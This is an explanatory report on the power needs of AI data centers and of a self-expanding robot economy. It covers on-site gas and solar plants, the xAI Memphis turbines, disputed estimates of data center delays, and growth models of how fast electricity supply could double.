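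An off-grid plant also needs spare generators, and it needs less spare capacity if the units are small. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 MW and each generator is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Three 400 MW turbines can carry the load, but the owner needs five, or 2,000 MW, to keep the chance of a shortfall near 0.1 percent. With 4.25 MW engines, 236 can carry the load, and 260, or 1,105 MW, give about the same reliability. Real failures are not always independent, since a gas leak or a bad batch of parts can stop many engines together.

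Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete off-grid plant typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. This is more than double the cost of the engines in the table because the plant must also power the cooling equipment and include spare units, batteries and electrical gear.

### What on-site plants still have to wait for

Gas is cheap and plentiful in much of the United States, but a gigawatt-scale plant needs a large pipeline to deliver it. At one Texas campus, the 150 million cubic feet of gas a day under contract would run about 750 MW of engines. A developer in Texas can often build the pipeline without federal approval of the route. Interstate pipelines take longer. Even a 13-mile branch line in Louisiana, which will supply new power plants for a Meta data center, is scheduled to take 19 months from federal filing to entering service.

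On-site plants also need transformers, switchgear and control systems, which Holbrook and colleagues think are increasingly what delays projects. But a plant beside its customer can often work at medium voltage, which avoids the much longer wait for high-voltage breakers.

The supply of construction workers is another limit. The United States has only 10,200 boilermakers, who install the pressure parts of steam plants. Installing piston engines doesn't take boilermakers, but it does take electricians, who are also needed to build the data center. Moving electrical and mechanical work into a factory cuts the labor on a data center site by about 63 percent and licensed electricians' hours by about 85 percent.

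### xAI in Memphis

By generating power on site, Elon Musk's company xAI got its Colossus data center running about eight months sooner than if it had waited for a larger grid supply. xAI announced in June 2024 that it would build Colossus in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The site's existing grid connection could supply about 8 MW, but the 100,000 Nvidia processors that xAI wanted to install would need roughly 150 MW. xAI rented gas generators on trailers and had the processors running that September, after 122 days of work. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, approved a 150 MW grid supply in November, and the substation for it entered service in May 2025.

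The generators were controversial. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines totaling about 420 MW. None had an air permit, but xAI and local officials considered them temporary machines that could run for up to 364 days without one. The group estimated the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases help form smog, and the nearest neighborhoods already had poor air. A modern 420 MW plant with pollution controls might emit 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 400 tons a year if it ran nonstop. The group's estimate is three to five times as high, which is plausible for turbines without such controls.

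In June 2025, air tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, said it intended to sue. In July, the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW, with pollution controls.

xAI built its second data center, Colossus 2, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border and put the power plant on the other side. An xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025. State officials let trailer-mounted turbines run there for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW. Opponents have challenged the exemption for the temporary turbines in federal court. A federal rule from January 2026 has since confirmed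 that turbines above a small size must meet federal emission standards, even on trailers.

The turbines also had trouble keeping up with changes in power demand. Thousands of AI processors start and stop calculating together, so demand at the first site jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings can twist a turbine's shaft and wear it out. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb them. S&P Global reports that large battery systems are online or under construction at both Colossus sites and OpenAI's Abilene campus. A robot factory would probably be easier to supply, because its thousands of machines would seldom start and stop at the same instant.

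xAI saved time by renting machines that already existed and running them before regulators had decided on a permit. A government could offer the same exemption to every robot factory. It could not offer them all rented turbines, since the world's fleet of mobile turbines is small.

### A gigawatt from solar panels and batteries

Solar panels need no gas pipeline or air permit, but supplying a steady load from them takes a lot of equipment. The energy research group Ember calculated in *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here and it changes everything* (2025) that in Las Vegas, 6 GW of panels with 17 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries could supply 97 percent of a constant 1 GW load over the year.

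The batteries can carry the full load for 17 hours, enough for a winter night and the dim hours before and after it. At a capacity factor of 0.25, the panels produce an average of 1.5 GW, 50 percent more than the load uses. The surplus covers battery losses and makes up for short winter days, though much of it goes to waste in summer. At the land use assumed earlier for solar farms, the panels would cover about 56 square miles. In cloudy Birmingham, England, the same equipment would supply only 62 percent of the load.

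The missing 3 percent is about 263 GWh a year. Most of the shortfall comes during long cloudy spells, when the batteries can run flat, so a factory that must never stop needs almost 1 GW of backup generators. They would run for the equivalent of 11 days a year. An assembly plant could skip the generators and accept 11 days of lost production.

| Cost of a steady 1 GW at rough 2026 prices ($ billion) | World prices | US prices |
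|---|---|---|
| 6 GW of solar, at $600 or $1,100 per kW | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 17 GWh of batteries, at $120 or $220 per kWh | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 1 GW of backup engines, at $1,000 per kW without spares | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 6.6 | 11.3 |

If the owner pays 10 percent of this each year for capital, plus $120 million for upkeep and gas, the electricity costs about $90 per megawatt-hour at world prices and $140 at US prices. Ember's estimate, at 2024 world prices and without backup, was $104. An earlier American study by Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, *Fast, Scalable, Clean, and Cheap Enough* (2024), estimated $109 for a system that gets 90 percent of its energy from solar and the rest from gas, and $86 for gas turbines alone. It estimated that the solar and gas system would take about two years to build.

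Few such systems exist. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, but the site has the grid as a backup. A gigawatt system would need 500 times as many panels.

Off-grid solar sites still need some electrical equipment. If the developer divides the site into 250 blocks, each with its own panels and batteries behind a 4 MW inverter, the inverters and transformers have to carry only the steady 1 GW, not the panels' 6 GW peak. The transformers can then be medium-voltage units, which are easier to get than large power transformers. The system also has to cope with short circuits. An engine or gas turbine delivers five to ten times its rated current into a short circuit, so a breaker easily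 detects the fault. An inverter delivers at most twice its rated current, which may not trip an ordinary breaker. Holbrook and colleagues expect off-grid solar sites to need synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that resemble generators but burn no fuel. Some come from companies that also make gas turbines, so solar developers would not entirely avoid those companies' queues.

### Factories for panels and batteries

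Solar power's main advantage is spare factory capacity. Factories can make very roughly 1,200 GW of panels a year, nearly twice what buyers install. Battery factories can make about 3,500 GWh of lithium-ion cells a year, also well above sales, although much of that capacity is set up to make cells for cars.

| Load to supply | Panels | Batteries | Factory time at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
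| 12 million robots, high case (21 GW) | 126 GW | 357 GWh | under 6 weeks |
| Doubling world industry, low case (1,130 GW) | 6,800 GW | 19,200 GWh | about 5.5 years |

The robots' share is small enough that idle factories could supply it without taking panels from other buyers. Doubling world industry with solar power would still take years, but less than half the twelve years it would take with gas turbines at the factories' planned 2030 output. The special economic zones might add a steady load of 200 GW in their fifth year, which would take 1,200 GW of panels in this design. The 800 GW estimated earlier would match the load on average over the year, but would not meet it through the night and the winter.

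Most of these factories are in China, which also installs far more than any other country. According to TechTrenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large power plants and storage of all kinds. US factories can assemble roughly 60 GW of panels a year, mostly from imported cells. A year's output would supply 10 GW of steady load, so powering the robots in the high case would take two years of US production. An American government in an arms race with China might have to stockpile panels early or pay for its own factories.

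### How many data centers were late

The data center boom has been a test of whether power shortages can stop an industry that has plenty of money and wants to build quickly. The best-known evidence that they can is the claim that half the capacity planned for 2026 would be late or canceled.

The research firm Sightline Climate reported in February 2026 that developers planned to complete 140 large data center projects that year, with a total capacity of 16 GW. According to Latitude Media, this figure was worldwide and nearly triple what the industry had built in 2025. Only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline concluded that 30 to 50 percent of the projects would slip to 2027 or later. E&E News' *Data center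 construction delays grow* lists power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment as the causes.

On April 1, Bloomberg cited Sightline's figures for the United States, where 12 GW was due and about 5 GW was under construction. Other outlets soon stated the claim more strongly, as Wilkins did in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*. Two weeks later, the *Financial Times* published a lower estimate that almost 40 percent of US projects were at risk of falling behind, based on satellite images analyzed by the firm SynMax, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* adds that the expected delays were longer than three months and that the companies denied them.

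The most detailed rebuttal came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline's figures miss much of the real construction and include many announcements that were never going to be ready in 2026. Using satellite analysis, they find more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent for data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they lease.

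SemiAnalysis sells forecasts and has an interest in calling its rivals' data bad, but an independent figure supports its criticism. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers' electricity demand grew 17 percent that year. The agency's total for the year was 485 TWh, so demand rose by about 70 TWh, or an average load of 8 GW. Sightline's count implies that the industry built less than 6 GW. Some of the new load came from older data centers filling up, but Sightline's list probably also missed a lot of new capacity.

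| Estimate | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | February 2026 | 30–50% of large projects due in 2026 will be late |
| SynMax | April 2026 | almost 40% of US projects at risk of delay |
| Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) | April 2026 | 35–50% of planned AI data centers behind schedule |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | June 2026 | forecasts for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for self-built data centers and under 5% for leased ones |
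| Currence | July 2026 | 30–50% of large capacity due in 2026 will be late |

*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) describes an estimate by the analytics firm Currence. The estimate gives exactly the same figures that Sightline gave five months earlier (16, 5 and 11 GW), so it is hardly independent confirmation.

Even the pessimistic forecasts imply rapid growth. For 2025, Sightline found that 26 percent of 110 projects were late. If about the same share of capacity was late, developers planned nearly 8 GW and completed a little under 6 GW. If half of the 16 GW planned for 2026 were late, they would complete 8 GW, about 40 percent more than in 2025. If 30 percent were late, they would complete 11 GW, almost twice the 2025 total. Final totals for 2026 do not exist yet.

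Individual sites show how uncertain these judgments are. In April, SynMax estimated that the first building at Shackelford County would be ready no earlier than December 2027, according to index.vn, while the developer's date was the second half of 2026. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the building to open imminently. At Abilene, Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were not online in June (Cleanview, *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*). The site nevertheless grew from an estimated 0.6 GW in April (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate*, 2026) to 0.824 GW of computing capacity by November (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, 2026).

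### Has power held back AI?

Epoch AI has made the strongest case that shortages have not stopped the data centers. In December 2025, four of its researchers published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* They argue that US power supply grew slowly for years because demand was flat, not because the country had lost the ability to build more. Gas, solar power and flexible demand could each supply a large part of what AI needs by 2030. These options may cost more than ordinary grid power, but AI companies will pay because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing.

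The costs at Abilene support this argument. Epoch AI estimates that its 824 MW cost $31.2 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. An on-site plant at $5 billion per gigawatt would add 13 percent to that cost. If the processors make up $23 billion of the $38 billion and last five years, leaving them unplugged for a year wastes $4.6 billion, nearly the price of the power plant. The lost sales would be far larger. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year at gross margins above 90 percent, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days. That estimate is probably near the top of the range, but the conclusion would hold even if revenue were a tenth as large.

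AI data centers kept growing despite constraints on electricity supply. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that AI capacity worldwide reached about 30 GW at the end of 2025. During this growth, in March 2025, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, called electricity the most acute constraint on US computing capacity.

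This is good evidence that power shortages have not stopped AI's growth, but weaker evidence that they have not slowed it, because nobody knows how fast AI companies would have grown with unlimited electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings near power. Utilities have also broken promises. *SemiAnalysis: US Grid Capacity May Turn Negative in 2027* (Li) describes developers who expected hundreds of megawatts in 2027 and then learned they would have to wait until 2029 or later. The grid operator PJM failed to secure as much generating capacity as it needed in 2025 (Gillett 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*). Gillett thinks the country has enough electricity for its data centers and that the difficulty is delivering it to them.

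Power could also become a tighter limit later. SemiAnalysis estimates that the US grid adds only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, and other customers need some of that. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI finding that fits poorly with the optimism of its later article. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a forecast that American AI data centers will reach 50 GW in 2030. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 500 GW in 2035 and use more electricity than all US customers buy today. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) includes a Goldman Sachs warning that is even more pessimistic.

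### Delays, extra costs and cancellations

Reports that the data center boom has stalled often group delayed projects with canceled ones, even though delayed data centers still open. The property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) finds that over half of projects faced delays in 2025. Many of these delays had little to do with power. A New Jersey developer building for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish its first 50 MW in four months. It took ten or eleven, which is still fast for the industry, because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical systems took longer to install than the building took to construct.

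Oracle's New Mexico project is a more serious case. In November 2025, the developer applied for permits for two separate gas-fired plants, each just under the pollution threshold that triggers a full federal review. Regulators objected, thousands of people sent comments, and in April 2026 the developer replaced the turbines with fuel cells. The fuel cells still need gas, and the pipeline company missed its contractual date of August 2026 because it had no approved route. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected first power in 2029. By September, SemiAnalysis expected gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028, if the project clears its remaining legal hurdles.

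AI companies have mostly chosen to pay more to avoid delays. They buy turbine slots at a premium, accept less efficient generators and order transformers before finishing the design of the building. Some also accept more interruptions. Microsoft says it left out on-site generators and backup power supplies for the AI processors at its Atlanta site because the local grid is reliable enough.

Cancellations are harder to interpret because they had several causes. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) estimates that cancellations involving local opposition totaled $260 billion or more for the year, but finds that most projects due in 2027 are already under way.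 Jeong (2026), in *Setbacks Grow for US AI Data Center Construction*, cites an October *Financial Times* report that at least 47 large US projects had been late, withdrawn or refused approval during the year. Problems with financing, power and permits all contributed.

Most canceled projects were at an early stage. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that canceling a project that never ordered equipment frees no transformers or turbines, and that a manufacturer with a three- or four-year queue can give any canceled slot to the next buyer. The cancellations so far would therefore do little to shorten the wait for a robot factory.

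### What a factory could afford

AI companies could pay to avoid the queues because each gigawatt earns them so much. Most factories could do the same. US manufacturers add about $2.9 trillion of value a year with an average electrical load of about 114 GW, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a $5 billion plant supplying one gigawatt would cost less than three months of the value added using its power.

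Aluminum smelters could not afford on-site power as easily as data centers could. A gigawatt running all year smelts about 630,000 tons of aluminum, which sells for $1.9 billion at $3,000 a ton, and the smelter must still pay for ore, labor and fuel. At market prices, its owner would usually wait for cheaper power. A government that needed the metal for an arms race would not have to wait, and the cost would be large but bearable. A second copy of world industry would use 1,130 GW. At $5 billion per gigawatt, on-site plants to supply it would cost less than $6 trillion, about 5 percent of a year's world output. Finding the engines would be much harder than finding the money, because INNIO would need more than a century to build them at its planned 2030 output.

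## What models of a self-expanding robot economy say about energy

Robots could build both power plants and more robots, so a robot economy could expand its own electricity supply. In most models of such an economy, physical output could double every one to two years once nearly all production goes into making more machines. Growth is slower before then. In the most detailed model, which starts from the current US economy, electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time.

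### Three stages and a one-year doubling

*The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), a Forethought analysis by Davidson and Hadshar that the AI 2027 team broadly accepts, predicts three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots take over the physical work, and automated factories build more automated factories. In the third, nanotechnology produces tiny machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

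The tenfold gain that comes before the robots arrive would take over 10,000 GW of electricity if it meant building nine more copies of world industry, each needing at least 1,130 GW by the earlier estimate. The total is three times the world's present average load. Better management could reduce this, but probably not by much. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles that models a fully automated economy, reports that US factories near the top of their industry produce about 50 percent more per unit of input than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of that gap, a gain of 10 to 20 percent. Most of a tenfold increase would have to come from more workers, longer hours and new technology.

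For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar put the first doubling time at about a year with current physical technology. They reason that once labor is no longer scarce, growth depends on how quickly machines and buildings can produce new ones of equal value. Rough US figures give a similar doubling time. In 2017 the country's productive capital, including roads and waterworks, was worth about $34 trillion by Binder's count, and that year's output was about $19.5 trillion. If all that output could become new capital, the stock would grow at a rate of 0.57 a year and double in 1.2 years. Wear would lengthen the doubling time, and running the factories at night would shorten it.

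For the whole system to double every year, power plants and grids must double every year too. Estimates that look only at the robot can easily miss this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a robot that replaces a $50,000-a-year worker and assumes it would be worth at least $250,000 a year to its owner. At a 200 percent annual return, the robot pays for itself in under six months, which implies a price of about $125,000. That price doesn't cover a power supply. A robot working with average industrial equipment around the clock might need 38 kW. At the $5,000 per kilowatt that data center developers pay for on-site power, the power plant would cost $190,000, more than the robot, and payback would take about 15 months. For a robot that needs only its own 500 watts, the power plant would cost $2,500.

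### Payback times from input-output tables

Binder, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 398 sectors. The model adds two more, for robots and computing, and uses their products to replace all human labor. It then looks for the fastest steady growth rate, g, at which the economy can supply everything it needs:

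x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every sector's yearly output. A gives the inputs each sector uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the buildings and machines each sector needs per unit of yearly output. The last term is the output left for expansion. This version leaves out consumption by people, so the result is an upper limit for these production methods.

| Limits included, with factories running around the clock | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
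|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The delays in this table average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Technology stays as it is, apart from the robots and AI. When Binder later allowed for production methods better suited to cheap robot labor, the central estimate fell to four to eight months per doubling.

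To find the slowest sector, one can calculate a payback time for each. For electric power, this is the electricity it takes to raise yearly output by one unit, including what all the suppliers use. Suppose an extra terawatt-hour of yearly output takes E terawatt-hours to build. A power sector with a yearly output P that grows at a rate g then spends EgP on its own expansion. It can't spend more than it produces:

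EgP ≤ P, so g ≤ 1/E

This limit is the growth bound. E is a broader version of a solar panel's energy payback time, which is the time the panel takes to deliver as much energy as its manufacture used.

| Sector | Payback with present energy sources | Payback with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
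| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With solar panels, electric power becomes the slowest of these sectors by a factor of about 20. Its growth bound is 0.64 a year, so it needs at least 1.1 years to double. The whole economy's growth rate falls from 1.15 a year to 0.48, a doubling time of 1.4 years. None of these payback times includes construction delays.

Most of a gas plant's energy comes from fuel that only needs to be extracted, while a solar farm requires equipment that factories must make. The comparison depends on how long present-day panels take to generate the energy used to make them, which engineers estimate at about a year. Even if energy were free, the modeled economy with present energy sources would grow at a rate of only about 1.5 per year, up from 1.15, because machine tools and steel would soon limit growth.

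Binder also compares complete power systems at expected 2030 costs, under slightly less favorable assumptions about the rest of the economy:

| Power source | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

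Fossil fuels allow the fastest growth in the model, but in practice gas turbines have the longest queues. Oil would also run short. Binder estimates that there is enough oil to build about one more copy of the world's capital stock, and enough natural gas to last until the economy is eight to ten times its present size.

A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of battery storage isn't nearly enough for reliable solar power, which is true if the four hours refer to the customer's load but not if they refer to the panels' full output. Ember's design for a steady 1 GW in Las Vegas has 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries. Four hours of the panels' full output would be 24 GWh, which is more than enough, while four hours of load would be only 4 GWh, and the customer would lose power every evening.

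### How delay slows growth

Construction delays matter because a half-built power plant has used energy but delivers none. Suppose a power sector spends a share f of its output on expansion, each unit of new yearly output takes E years of that output to build, and the new plant starts work d years after the energy is spent. Output then grows according to

dP/dt = (f/E) × P(t − d)

The right side contains P(t − d) because the plants starting up today used energy produced d years ago, when the sector was smaller. If output grows steadily, P(t) is proportional to exp(gt), and substituting this gives

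g = (f/E) × exp(−gd)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay holds back a fast-growing economy more than a slow-growing one. With f = 1 and E = 1, output doubles in 0.7 years with no delay, 1.2 years with a one-year delay and 2.0 years with a three-year delay.

Binder uses an equation of the same form and points out that the delay hardly matters when it is much shorter than the doubling time. When the delay is longer, it largely determines the growth rate, and more productive equipment helps only a little. For instance, with a three-year delay, cutting E from 1 year to 0.1 shortens the doubling time from 2.0 years to 0.8. Without the delay, the same improvement would make growth ten times faster.

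A realistic f is well below 1, because most machines do something other than build power plants. In the solar version of the input-output model, growth of 0.48 a year multiplied by a payback time of 1.57 years gives an f of 0.75, so three-quarters of all electricity goes, directly or through suppliers, into building and maintaining the power supply. This assumes that all output is reinvested. If people consumed half of it, f would be roughly 0.38.

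Supplying power through the night raises E. In Ember's design, the panels generate about 13 TWh a year but deliver only 8.5 TWh to the customer. If the panels' energy payback time is 1.57 years, making them uses the equivalent of 21 TWh of electricity. The batteries add 2 to 4 TWh, based on the energy use given earlier for lithium-ion cells. Dividing the total by 8.5 gives a payback time of 2.7 to 2.9 years for the whole system. If the panels' payback time were one year, the system's would be about 1.8 to 2 years. The table uses 2.5 years for round-the-clock solar and rounds the input-output figure to 1.6.

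| Doubling time in years | f | E | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Solar, all output reinvested | 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Solar, half reinvested | 0.38 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Round-the-clock solar, all reinvested | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Round-the-clock solar, half reinvested | 0.38 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

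A solar farm with batteries takes one to two years from order to power. Builders spend energy on it gradually, so the average delay is roughly half the construction time, or six months to a year. A solar-powered economy that reinvests everything would therefore double about every two to three years with today's equipment. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests only half of its output, mainly because that figure assumes the present energy mix. For an electrified economy at today's costs, the article estimates doubling times closer to two years than one.

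A four-year queue for turbines keeps f low until the turbine factories expand, because the economy can't put more energy into turbines than those factories can use. Time in the queue doesn't count toward d, since the factory spends almost no energy on a turbine it hasn't started.

Much lighter equipment could eventually make the energy payback time very short. Much of the weight of today's panels is glass and metal that protect them for 25 years, but an economy that doubles every few months could use panels that last one year. One possible design uses solar cells in a plastic film unrolled over the ground, and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. Including 1,000 km of transmission line, this system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Counting the factories and construction delays, it could double in a little over two weeks. But the cells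 are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have run the battery's key catalyst for only hundreds of hours, so an expansion could not start with this design using today's factories.

### The first doubling

A steady growth rate describes an economy that already consists mostly of mines, machine shops and power plants, but the US economy mostly produces services and consumer goods. In the second part of the series, Binder models a planner who converts the US economy into the first kind as fast as possible while people keep consuming as much as they do now. This version divides the economy into 71 sectors, and each can grow only as fast as the others supply it with machines and buildings.

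In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect, and because expanding them takes a lot of capital. With factories running around the clock and no construction delays, utility output doubles in 2.4 years. With an average delay of half a year and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the factories that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

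These results weaken one of AI 2027's answers about energy, that the robot economy would at first buy or cannibalize what the human economy has. Binder tested this by letting the planner dismantle existing buildings and machines and reuse the parts. Even at an unrealistically high recovery rate, reusing parts brought the first doubling of utilities forward by at most a few months. People need most of the existing equipment, and houses and shops are of little use for building factories. Cannibalizing could still help a small robot economy that needs only a few percent of the country's power.

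A first doubling in about four years may be too optimistic if gas supplies the power. Average US generation is 506 GW, so doubling it with gas would take about 840 GW of plants, containing some 560 GW of gas turbines. At present capacity, the world's factories would need more than eight years to make those turbines. Round-the-clock solar fits the schedule better. It would take about 3,000 GW of panels and 8,600 GWh of batteries, each roughly two and a half years of the world's factory capacity. The United States would have to import nearly all of them, but the model holds trade at its present level.

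The model misses the turbine problem because its sectors are too broad. In the 71-sector tables, gas turbines belong to the same sector as tractors and air conditioners, and large transformers share one with household appliances. The planner can therefore expand turbine production as if any machinery factory could cast single-crystal blades. Binder also leaves order backlogs out of the delays used for the faster-growth estimates, because multi-year backlogs "reflect queue depth, not build time." Those delays cover only the time to build each product, which the series puts at three months for a power transformer.

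This is right for an economy in steady growth, where every factory has expanded in step with its customers and orders are filled without long waits. In an exchange about semiconductors, Binder, commenting as djbinder, argued that an economy can compensate for long lead times by making more of the product, but this works only after the extra factories are running. In the first few years, a robot economy would have to use existing turbine and transformer factories, so the four-year estimate is probably too short for a buildout that relies on gas.

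### How fast robot production has grown

Robot production is unlikely to limit the pace of expansion. In Binder's modeled transition, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year, about when electricity output first doubles. Epoch AI studied robot production directly, assuming that human managers and workers run the factories.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
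|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Growth in humanoids is hard to extrapolate because it starts from so few robots, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600.

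To estimate what a sudden rise in demand could do, Epoch AI looked at earlier emergencies and compared yearly growth before and after each shock:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× |
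| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise would mean doubling every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for established types. The rubber program grew faster, but it started from almost nothing and took four years to build the industry even with wartime funding.

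If demand for humanoid robots surged at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, and that exceeding 15 million would take unusual luck. Much of the first year would be spent building factories, which takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

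AI 2027's million robots a month is only slightly above this range, but the scenario reaches it by the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's example, humanoid production is about 200,000 a year when the surge begins, so the scenario requires a 60-fold increase in one year. The increase was less than fivefold in every emergency in the table. Superintelligent managers would surely do better than wartime ministries, but they would have to achieve an increase more than ten times as large while the new factories were still being built.

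Having many robots also doesn't guarantee that their numbers will keep multiplying. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes four situations. In the first, which is the present one, factories run by people make practically all androids. In the second, androids do some of the work, but people's factories still account for most of it. In the third, the android population can sustain itself but levels off, and in the fourth it keeps growing. The population levels off if growth creates obstacles to further growth, and a power supply that can't keep up would be one.

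### The case for slow physical change

Skeptics' best argument against a rapidly self-expanding robot economy is that, even if robots can build robots, an economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. Better machines add little while other essential parts lag behind. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth, even if the machines they already had kept improving.

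Electricity is a plausible weak link because every factory uses it. How much a shortage would hurt depends on how easily other things can replace it. A common formula for inputs that are hard to substitute is

Y = 1 / (s/P + (1 − s)/X)

where Y is total output, P the power supply, X everything else, and s electricity's share of spending, roughly 2 percent in the United States. All three quantities start at 1. If X grows tenfold and P doesn't grow at all, output still rises 8.5-fold. If nothing can replace electricity, output doesn't rise. Heavy industry is closer to the second case. The best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the energy that the laws of thermodynamics require, so even perfect plants could do no more than double their output from the same energy.

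Physical work might also take much longer to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Moravec's paradox is the old observation that reasoning is easier for computers than walking or picking things up. In the example, computing power grows by 22 percent a year, and physical tasks need ten million times as much of it as cognitive ones. If computing power doubled every year, physical automation would take about 27 years. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble boxes, which suggests that ten million is too high.

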